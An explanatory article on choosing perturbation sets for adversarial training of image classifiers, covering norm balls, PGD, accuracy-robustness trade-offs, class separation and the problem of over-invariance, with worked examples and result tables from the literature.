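# Choosing perturbation sets for adversarial training, and the risk of over-invariance

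## What is a perturbation set, and what does training against one do?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its designers train it on labelled examples by adjusting its parameters until the loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse, is small on average. Researchers in this area often use three datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as horse and truck, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

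A classifier can do well on test pictures and still fail on pictures that differ only minutely from ones it gets right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed an ImageNet network's answer by moving each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST they allowed larger steps, a quarter of the range from black to white, and one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which trains the classifier to give altered pictures the labels of the originals.

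For each input x, a perturbation set contains all the altered versions of x that training teaches the classifier to give x's label. Someone has to decide which alterations to include. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, informally define the set as the examples "considered to be equivalent to x". Much of the difficulty in choosing a set arises because this definition doesn't specify who judges the equivalence.

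### Norm balls

Most of the literature uses a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original. The distance ε is the radius. Write δ for the list of changes to the pixel values. Four ways of measuring the size of δ are common:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them up and take the root.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.
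- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that change at all, by however much. (Strictly speaking this is not a norm, but the field calls it one.)

Researchers have settled on customary radii for testing. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), a benchmark of attacks, uses 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10, and 40, 3.0 and 4/255 for ImageNet, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. These radii can't be converted into one another. For CIFAR-10, neither the ℓ2 ball nor the ℓ∞ ball contains the other. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 radius. But an ℓ2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, which is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

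A classifier for two-pixel pictures shows what follows from this. It computes a score by giving the left pixel a weight of 1 and the right pixel a weight of −1. A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the answer is A. Now suppose an attacker can change the input within a radius of 0.12.

Under ℓ∞ the attacker may move both pixels by the full 0.12. Darkening the left and brightening the right gives (0.48, 0.52), which lowers the score by 0.24 to −0.04 and flips the answer to B. Under ℓ2 the two changes share one budget, so the attacker does best by moving each pixel by about 0.085, which lowers the score by about 0.17 and leaves it positive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the general rule that the largest possible shift in a linear score is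 ε times the dual norm of the weights. ℓ∞ and ℓ1 are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual.

| Norm of the attack | Size of the weights in the dual norm | Largest drop at radius 0.12 | Score left | Radius at which the answer can flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| ℓ2 | 1.41 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The classifier, the input and the number 0.12 are the same in every row, but the classifier counts as vulnerable under ℓ∞ and as robust under the other two norms. Under ℓ0, changing one pixel is enough to fool the classifier, since the attacker can darken the left pixel to any value below 0.4.

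The gap between the rows is modest with two pixels, but it widens quickly as the picture gets larger. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for n weights of average magnitude m, an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They consider this the main reason adversarial examples exist.

### Sets that are not balls

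Many changes that mean nothing to a person fall outside any small norm ball. Tilting a photograph by a few degrees leaves the scene looking the same but changes many of the pixel values a good deal. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used a perturbation set of all rotations of up to 30° combined with shifts of up to roughly 10% of the picture's width and height. Each member is described by three numbers, an angle and two shifts, so they could try a grid of 775 combinations on every picture. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 93% of the unmodified pictures, but on only 3% when they picked the worst combination for each picture.

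Blur is another such change. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) assembled fifteen kinds of image corruption, including snow, fog, compression artefacts and several types of blur, each at five strengths. Their benchmark measures average performance across the corrupted images. Adversarial training is stricter because only performance on the worst perturbation in the set counts.

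For text, a perturbation set can consist of word substitutions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed every word of a film review to be replaced with a similar one, such as "films" with "movies" or "best" with "better". They took the candidates from each word's near neighbours in a space of word meanings that keeps opposites apart, and used a language model to exclude swaps that made the sentence implausible. The median review has 10³¹ variants under these rules, too many to list.

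### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form. Let θ stand for the classifier's parameters, (x, y) for an example and its label, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed changes. Training then looks for the θ that solves

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

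where E is the average over examples. The inner maximum is an attack: it finds the allowed change on which the current classifier does worst. The outer minimum is ordinary training, carried out on the result of that attack. If the loss is small at the worst point in the set, it is small everywhere in the set, so a perfect solution would leave an attacker with nothing to find. S is also where the designer's threat model enters, that is, the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and is able to change.

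Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which for an ℓ∞ ball goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. It shows, for each value, whether raising or lowering it makes the loss go up. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
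3. Project back into the set: wherever a value has moved more than ε from the original, return it to exactly ε away.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and hand the final picture to the training procedure with the original label.

Suppose the search on the two-pixel classifier has a radius of 0.12 and steps of 0.05, and its random start is (0.63, 0.34), where the score is 0.29. The loss for class A rises when the left pixel gets darker and the right one brighter, so the search moves to (0.58, 0.39), then (0.53, 0.44), then (0.48, 0.49), where the score is −0.01 and the answer has flipped. The next step would land outside the ball, at (0.43, 0.54), so projection brings it back to (0.48, 0.52), the worst point in the ball.

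Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST, and a radius of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255 for CIFAR-10. More recent practice is similar. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of 2/255, and estimate that each round of training with such an attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

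Training on random noise does not make a network robust to attacks, though it would take much less compute than training on worst-case changes. The effects of random changes on the score mostly cancel, whereas an attacker chooses changes that all push the score in the same direction. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on worst-case steps cut one type of network's error on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

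Anyone choosing a perturbation set also needs a way to search it, and PGD does not work well on every set. The evidence for ℓ∞ balls is encouraging. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual pictures, and the losses it reached were nearly all alike. But Engstrom and colleagues found that for rotations and shifts, gradient steps often got stuck at poor solutions. For training, they instead drew ten random transformations of each picture and kept the worst.

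### Measuring the result

A trained classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under every attack tried within the perturbation set. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack.

Measured robust accuracy depends on which attacks are tried. The same group's MNIST network scored 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, but 89.3% against 100 steps from twenty starting points, because the longer search found more of the network's failures. Published robust accuracies are therefore upper limits, and weak attacks have made many of them too high. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free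 Attacks*. It is a fixed set of four attacks, two of them improved versions of PGD, and needs no tuning by the user. When they ran it on more than 50 published classifiers, it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in almost every case. It has since become the usual test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as widely accepted.

A certified defence comes with a proof that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout a stated set around an input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved such a guarantee in the ℓ2 norm for randomized smoothing in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Jung and Szyller (2026) note in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample inside the stated radius refutes a certificate, while a robust accuracy of 90% already allows for failures. The proof does not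 show that the classifier's answer is correct at every point in the set.

### The oracle and the two kinds of error

Judging whether a classifier's answer is right requires a standard outside the classifier. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this standard the oracle, a function that gives any possible input its true label, or marks it as garbage if it shows nothing recognisable. For pictures, the oracle is in practice the judgement of human labellers. A change to an input is label-preserving if the oracle's answer stays the same and label-changing if the oracle gives a different label.

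A sensitivity-based adversarial example changes a classifier's output without changing the true label. For instance, an attacker can add faint noise to a correctly classified handwritten 3 so that the classifier outputs 8, though people still see a 3. In an invariance-based adversarial example, the true label changes but the output stays the same, as when the attacker redraws part of the stroke so that people see a 5 and the classifier still outputs 3. Tramèr and colleagues show a 3 that becomes a 5 when only 20 pixels change. A classifier that doesn't respond to such changes is over-invariant.

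The min-max objective does not include the oracle and simply assigns the label y to x + δ for every δ in S. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as using a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" in place of a human. Copying is harmless only if every point in the set keeps the original label. The whole method depends on this assumption, which usually goes unstated. Goodfellow and colleagues did defend it for their MNIST radius of 0.25, arguing that each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. The assumption fails at larger radii. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. That grey picture then belongs to the sets around every 3 and every 5, and no classifier can give it both labels.

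Even in the two-pixel example, the correct label depends on the oracle. The ℓ∞ attacker moved (0.6, 0.4) to (0.48, 0.52), which changed the classifier's answer from A to B. This is a mistake if the true label is A whenever the left pixel is above 0.3, and training against it is then sensible. But if the true label is A only when the left pixel is the brighter one, B is correct for the new input, and adversarial training at this radius would penalise the classifier for giving that answer. No simple norm follows human judgement closely enough to rule out the second case. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which builds attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, acknowledges that none of these distances is a perfect measure of what looks similar to people.

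Training places no direct constraint on the classifier outside the perturbation set, so it can make two opposite mistakes there. It may change its answer when the correct label has not changed. Engstrom and colleagues, for example, found that training on an ℓ∞ ball gave classifiers no general protection against rotations. The classifier may also keep its answer when the correct label has changed, such as by still calling an image a 3 after it has been redrawn as a 5. If the set contains only label-preserving changes, a classifier that gives the same answer across the set can make this second mistake only outside it. If the set also includes label-changing perturbations, such a classifier makes the mistake inside the set. Robust accuracy does not detect the mistake there, because it compares each answer with the original label and so counts calling the redrawn 5 a 3 as correct.

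## What does a larger training radius cost in accuracy?

A classifier trained at a larger radius usually withstands stronger attacks but misclassifies more unmodified pictures. Hou and Liu (2026) measured both effects on CIFAR-10 in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*. They trained five copies of ResNet-18, a common image network with about 11 million parameters, each at a different ℓ∞ radius, and attacked every copy at every radius with 20 steps of PGD. Training at radius 0 is ordinary training. The entries below are percentages of test pictures classified correctly.

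| Training radius | Clean accuracy | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

Clean accuracy falls by 11 points from the top row to the bottom, while accuracy under the strongest attack rises from nothing to 43.10%. For the attacks in between, accuracy rises with the training radius and then falls or levels off, and the best classifier is usually the one trained at the radius of the attack. A smaller training radius leaves part of the attacker's range uncovered, while a larger one makes the classifier ignore differences that this attacker could not produce, some of which would have helped it classify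 the pictures. The one exception is the attack at 4/255, where training at 8/255 gives accuracy 0.2 points higher, or about 20 of the 10,000 test pictures. The same exception appears with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, but not with a larger network on either dataset.

The first increase in training radius offers by far the best trade-off. Going from 0 to 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by two points and raises accuracy against attacks of that size by 29 points. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 4.4 points and raises accuracy at 8/255 by 6.5 points, but it also lowers accuracy against the weaker attacks at 1/255 and 2/255. Someone who expects only those weaker attacks would therefore get lower accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs by training at 8/255 as a precaution instead of at 4/255.

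The loss in accuracy also varies with the task. On CIFAR-100, the same network's clean accuracy drops from 75.42% to 55.62% over this range of radii. Differences in architecture don't explain such losses, since *VanillaBench* compared published robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same architecture and still found a substantial gap in accuracy.

### One network for several radii

Hou and Liu propose a threat-conditional network, a single classifier that takes the attack radius as a second input. A small side network converts the radius into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's internal activations. The main network uses the same weights for every radius, and the side network adds only 4.6% more parameters. Each training step draws a radius at random, choosing zero more often than the others, and attacks the picture within that radius.

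Given the correct radius, this network scores 93.85% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.16% under attacks at 8/255. It beats the specialised classifiers in the table at every radius except zero. The results are weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes. Clean accuracy there is 54.99%, compared with 60.40% for ordinary training, and accuracy at 8/255 is 34.01%, compared with 36.76% for the specialised classifier.

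However, an attacker has no reason to reveal the radius. With the setting left at zero, the CIFAR-10 network keeps its high clean accuracy but gets only 11.68% right under attack at 8/255. With the setting fixed at 8/255, clean accuracy drops to 87.44%. The operator must therefore still choose between clean accuracy and robustness at test time, and Hou and Liu leave the case of an unknown radius to future work. Still, the network fixed at 8/255 outperforms the specialist for that radius on clean images (87.44% against 84.07%) and under attack (45.16% against 43.10%), so at least part of the accuracy loss in the table comes from how the specialists were trained.

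### Training beyond 8/255

Older results cover a radius where some changes become visible. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 and at 16/255 with several methods, including ordinary PGD training and TRADES. TRADES applies the usual loss to the unmodified picture and adds a penalty, weighted by β, for any difference between the network's outputs on that picture and on an attacked version.

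| Method | Training radius | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 | Gradient attack at 16/255 | Random-search attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.12 | 48.58 | 15.77 | 26.47 |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.21 | 26.73 | 32.25 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.42 | 19.27 | 27.82 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.12 | 10.10 | 18.87 |

PGD training at 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 16 points and raises accuracy against the gradient attack at that radius by 11 points. Training TRADES at 16/255 makes it worse on every measure. Its clean accuracy falls by five points, and it becomes less robust even at that radius.

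Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict in the training objective. In their example, a picture of a frog starts to look like a deer once an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 16/255, but the model is still trained to answer "frog". (Their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, relaxes this requirement.) The conflict may be only part of the explanation, because they also cite earlier work in which the training loss stopped improving early at large radii. That would be an optimisation failure, which could happen even if every label were right. We can't separate the two causes using the table.

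Like the radius, the TRADES weight β trades clean accuracy against robust accuracy. When *ExGrad* (2026) raised β from 3 to 9, clean accuracy fell from 84.94% to 82.40% and accuracy under PGD rose from 50.23% to 53.12%. But with a different training method and a larger network, *ExGrad* beat a strong baseline on both clean accuracy, by 3.84 points, and accuracy under AutoAttack, by 1.75 points. Both can improve together only while existing methods fall short of the best possible trade-off, so this result leaves open whether the best trade-off still requires giving up some clean accuracy.

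### A problem where nothing avoids the loss

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which it must. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise. Take p to be 90%.
- Each of d weak features is a random number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Its mean is η times the label, where η is small. Take η to be 2/√d.

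With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.02, and the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. Averaging all of them cancels most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of 0.01 around a mean of 0.02. The average has the wrong sign only when it falls more than two standard deviations below its mean, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely heavily on the weak features.

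Now suppose an attacker can move every feature by up to 0.04, which is 4/√d. For an example with label +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by that amount. Their average then centres on −0.02, and its sign is right only 2.3% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.04 can't change its sign, and a classifier that uses only that feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack.

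Combining both kinds of feature doesn't help. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if any classifier has a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on this problem, its robust accuracy is at most

p/(1 − p) × δ

against an ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of at least 2η. For p = 0.9, robust accuracy can be at most nine times the clean error. The most accurate possible classifier here weighs all the features together and is right about 98.8% of the time, so its robust accuracy can't exceed about 11%.

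The proof depends on the attacker's ability to make examples of one class look like the other. Some inputs have a strong feature of +1 but weak features that look like those of a −1 example. In clean data these inputs are rare, because they come only from the 10% of −1 examples whose strong feature is wrong, and their correct label is −1. An attacker can make them common by altering the weak features of +1 examples whose strong feature is correct, and the correct label is then +1. The classifier can't separate the two cases, so to be right on the clean inputs it must be wrong on the attacked ones. The ratio of attacked to clean inputs is 0.9 to 0.1, which gives the factor of nine.

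The argument requires a strong feature that is sometimes wrong and a radius large enough to shift the weak features from one class's mean to the other's. It does not depend on the amount of training data or the kind of classifier.

The true label is also open to dispute. After the attack, a typical +1 example has a strong feature that favours +1 by 9 to 1 and weak features that favour −1 by about 3,000 to 1. Someone who knew how the data were generated, but didn't know about the attack, would put the odds of −1 at about 330 to 1. If the oracle uses all the features, the attack has changed the true label, and the strong feature is what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust. Tsipras and colleagues instead think of the weak features as pixel patterns that people don't notice. In that case the true label stays the same, and the classifier shouldn't have relied on the weak features.

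Experiments show some of the same behaviour. Tsipras and colleagues trained on subsets of several image datasets and found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST. With more data, the advantage shrank and then reversed. This may be because a classifier can't learn the weak features reliably from a small dataset, so it loses little by ignoring them.

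Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, show that a similar preference for weak features can arise from the training process alone. In their model, a picture consists of patches. A few patches carry a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ears, and many carry a weak one, such as texture. They prove that ordinary training of a two-layer network mostly picks up the weak features, while adversarial training suppresses them and strengthens the strong ones. The classes in their model lie much further apart than the attack radius, and a network that is both accurate and robust exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

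### Are the classes far enough apart?

If real photographs are like the data of Li and Li, the loss that Hou and Liu measured is avoidable in principle. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real photographs are like that data. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, and they measured the ℓ∞ distances in four image datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet's classes).

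| Dataset | Smallest distance between training pictures of different classes | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture of another class | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

In every row, pictures from different classes are more than twice the attack radius apart, so the balls of that radius around them never overlap. The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a handful of very noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels.

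Yang and colleagues prove that in such a case a perfect classifier exists. It assigns every input to the class with the nearest member. If the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212 held for every picture that could turn up, an unmodified picture of a horse would be at distance 0 from the horses and at least 0.212 from every other class. After an attacker moved it by less than 0.106, it would still be less than 0.106 from a horse and more than 0.106 from any other class. The classifier would still answer "horse", so both clean and robust accuracy would be 100%. The distances also change gradually as the input moves, so the classifier comes from a locally Lipschitz function, one whose output can't change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

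The theorem doesn't apply to the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. The two classes in that problem follow normal distributions, which extend without limit, so the classes overlap and have no positive separation. Yang and colleagues add that the lower bound for that problem requires a radius at least as large as the distance between the class means, whereas the usual radii for images are far smaller than the distances they measured.

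But their measurements carry less weight than the theorem. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is large if any one of their 3,072 values differs greatly, and this is nearly always true of unrelated photographs. Photographs of two different horses are usually as far apart as a photograph of a horse and one of a truck. The construction works because it measures the distance to every possible horse image, but a training procedure has only the ones in its dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, so their results don't imply perfect accuracy on the full distribution.

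Distances between existing pictures also don't show how far one can alter a picture before its true label changes. By the table, CIFAR-10 classifiers could in principle be robust up to a radius of 0.106, or about 27/255. Yet Addepalli and colleagues found pictures that had partly turned into another class at 16/255, and many that had changed completely at 32/255. An attacker can create pictures that don't occur among natural photographs, and the separation theorem gives all of them the original label, so its "perfect" classifier is perfect only in robust accuracy.

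### Memorising the training set

Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy at the usual radius of 8/255 to the training methods, and their best evidence is the gap between training and test results. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of the unmodified training pictures and about 93% of the attacked ones, compared with 83.51% and 43.51% for test pictures. The network was therefore able to be both accurate and robust on the training set, where requiring a constant answer within each ball caused almost no conflict, but the rule it learned didn't generalize to new pictures.

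They then tried dropout, a standard remedy for memorisation that switches off a random part of the network at each training step. The results support their diagnosis more than this remedy. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10%, close to the 96.66% of ordinary training with dropout, and raised its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. Dropout helped much less on CIFAR-10. It raised the best robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32%, but that network's clean accuracy barely changed and stayed about nine points below that of ordinary training.

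A shortage of data could explain why the remedy falls short. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), Prach and Lampert prove that robust learning can need vastly more examples than accurate learning, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. They call the result "No Free Robustness". For 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, their construction has 23 features:

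1. Twenty-two of them are +1 or −1 at random. There are about 4.2 million possible combinations, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each.
2. The last feature is a tiny number whose sign is the label.

Learning to classify unperturbed inputs is easy, because the sign of the last feature always gives the right label. However, an attacker can set that feature to zero with a tiny change, so a robust classifier needs the table. But 50,000 examples reveal at most 1.2% of the table's entries. Any learning method can only guess the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%. A classifier with the full table could reach 100%.

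The theorem establishes only that such cases can occur, since no photograph is labelled by an arbitrary table. Prach and Lampert looked for signs of the same structure in CIFAR-10. They used principal components, which are directions in the space of pixel values, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. After they removed the first 512 of the 3,072 components, only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network trained on what was left still reached about 85% test accuracy. A network given only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variation, was right 39% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An attacker could easily erase signals that small.

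At the other end, the first 16 components hold about 72% of the variation, but a network trained on them reached only about 43% accuracy on the test set. Prach and Lampert also tried keeping those 16 and the faint components while discarding the ones in between. Ordinary training then reached 86% accuracy, but robust training reached only 35% certified accuracy. Photographs thus seem to contain something like the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, and a classifier that can't use them must learn from features that generalise less readily.

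In the same experiments, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points to certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. More computation on the same data added much less.

Prach and Lampert assume that accurate and robust classifiers of photographs exist, because people are both. Tsipras and colleagues had already answered this argument by pointing out that people score below the best networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. A classifier as robust as a person might then be as accurate as a person and still score below an ordinary network on such a benchmark.

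### When the classes overlap

Separation fails if the same picture could belong to more than one class. The best possible classifier then makes some errors even without an attacker, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) calculates exactly how much an ℓ2 attacker adds to the Bayes error in a simple case with two classes. Each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, the means are at μ and −μ, and the first class makes up a share π of the data.

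For any radius ε below the length of μ, the most robust classifier is provably a straight cut between the classes. If the classes are equally common, the best cut lies halfway between the means with or without an attacker, so robustness doesn't reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs. If one class is rarer, the best cut moves further towards that class as ε grows. No single classifier can then be the most accurate both with and without an attacker, even with unlimited data and computing power.

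One of their examples has means at 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 1, a rare class with a 20% share and a radius of 0.5. Working it through gives these figures:

| | Most accurate classifier | Most robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "rare class" above | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Clean accuracy | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Share of the rare class recognised without an attack | 62% | 35% |

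Accuracy falls by 2.5 points overall but by much more for the rare class. The effect can be more drastic with three classes. Dobriban and colleagues describe a case in which the middle class has a 30% share and its neighbours 35% each, and the more robust classifier never predicts the middle class.

Whether equally common classes avoid the trade-off also depends on the norm. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the best linear classifier in this setting reduces each feature's mean by ε before weighting it and drops every feature whose mean is smaller than ε. If the features differ in strength, it loses useful information even when the classes are balanced. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) similarly reports no loss of clean accuracy in some cases and a fixed loss in others, even with unlimited data.

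Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that the classes of real photographs overlap, giving the example of a dog seen from behind that could pass for a cat. In reply to the argument from separated datasets, they note that when people relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, they disagreed on more than a third of them. In their analysis, requiring a constant answer within a ball increases the overlap, because each point takes on its neighbours' labels as well as its own. From estimates of how densely each class fills the space of pictures, they calculate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 67.49% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The best certified classifier they cite had reached 62.84%.

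That limit looks too low. The argument for it is meant to cover every classifier, with or without a certificate, yet Hou and Liu's network trained at 2/255 kept 79.28% accuracy against PGD at the same radius. PGD misses some failures, but it would have to miss them on nearly 12 of every 100 test pictures for the limit to hold. The density estimates are a more likely source of the discrepancy, since a dataset of this size covers a 3,072-dimensional space very thinly. The general argument still holds. If some pictures are truly ambiguous, no classifier can be right about them, and requiring robustness extends the errors to nearby pictures.

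In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) prove a bound on the distance between the decision boundaries of the most robust classifier and the most accurate one. Within any bounded region, this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the accurate classifier's boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth, where ε is the training radius. The example above fits the smooth case. The cut moved by 0.69 at a radius of 0.5, and it would move by less than 0.04 at a radius of 0.05.

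The result assumes that there are two classes, that one gives way to the other at a steady rate across the boundary, and that the classifier can take any shape. Morris and colleagues contrast this last assumption with the work of Tsipras and colleagues, which they describe as a result about linear classifiers, but the Tsipras theorem covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because even a small shift in the boundary can greatly reduce accuracy when many examples lie close to it. In the problem with 10,000 weak features, a radius of 0.04 is enough to carry almost all of one class across the boundary.

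For finite datasets, the proof requires a number of examples that grows like (1/ε)^(kd), where ε is the radius, d is the number of dimensions, and k is between 1.5 and 3. With 3,072 pixel values and a radius of 8/255, that expression exceeds 10^6,900, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to a classifier trained on 50,000 photographs.

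## How can a classifier become too invariant?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore certain changes, but classifiers trained without it also learn to ignore important differences. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, altered photographs until they showed something else, without changing an ordinarily trained network's output for any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Two months earlier, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, described a similar failure in face recognition, where networks still identified the same person after the face changed significantly.

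### Pre-images

The pre-image of an input x is the set of inputs that give the same result as x in a network. The result can be the activations at some layer, the logits (the raw class scores the network converts into probabilities) or the final label. These sets are nested, because inputs with equal activations at one layer also have equal logits, and inputs with equal logits get the same label.

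A useful classifier needs large pre-images, since all the ways of writing a 3 should get the label 3. It becomes too invariant when a pre-image also contains inputs with other true labels. For example, the two-pixel classifier that subtracts the right pixel from the left gives both (0.6, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.05) a score of 0.2. If the true label is A when the left pixel is above 0.3 and B otherwise, the first input is an A and the second is a B. Jacobsen and colleagues call the second input an invariance-based adversarial example, and their definition doesn't limit its distance from the first.

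### Swapping what the classifier ignores

Pre-images are hard to explore in an ordinary network because many of its layers discard information. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network that discards nothing until the last step. A typical layer splits its input into two halves, a and b. It keeps a unchanged and replaces b with b + g(a), where g can be any small network. Subtracting g(a) recovers b, so the whole network can be run backwards. For an MNIST digit, 784 pixel values go in and 784 numbers come out. Ten of these are the logits, which alone determine the label. Jacobsen and colleagues call the other 774 the nuisance variables.

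To build a picture with the logits of a 3 and the nuisance variables of a 7, the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the 3 through the network and keep its ten logits.
2. Run the 7 through the network and keep its 774 nuisance variables.
3. Put the two sets of numbers together and run the network backwards.

The new picture has exactly the same logits as the 3, so the network classifies it as a 3 with the same confidence. But in experiments on MNIST and ImageNet, such pictures resembled whichever image had supplied the nuisance variables, so the logits don't capture what makes a digit a 3.

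The network's ImageNet error was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18, so it wasn't unusually weak for its time. Jacobsen and colleagues also found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting pictures over 3,000 gradient steps until each picture's logits nearly matched those of a different picture, so invertibility wasn't the cause either.

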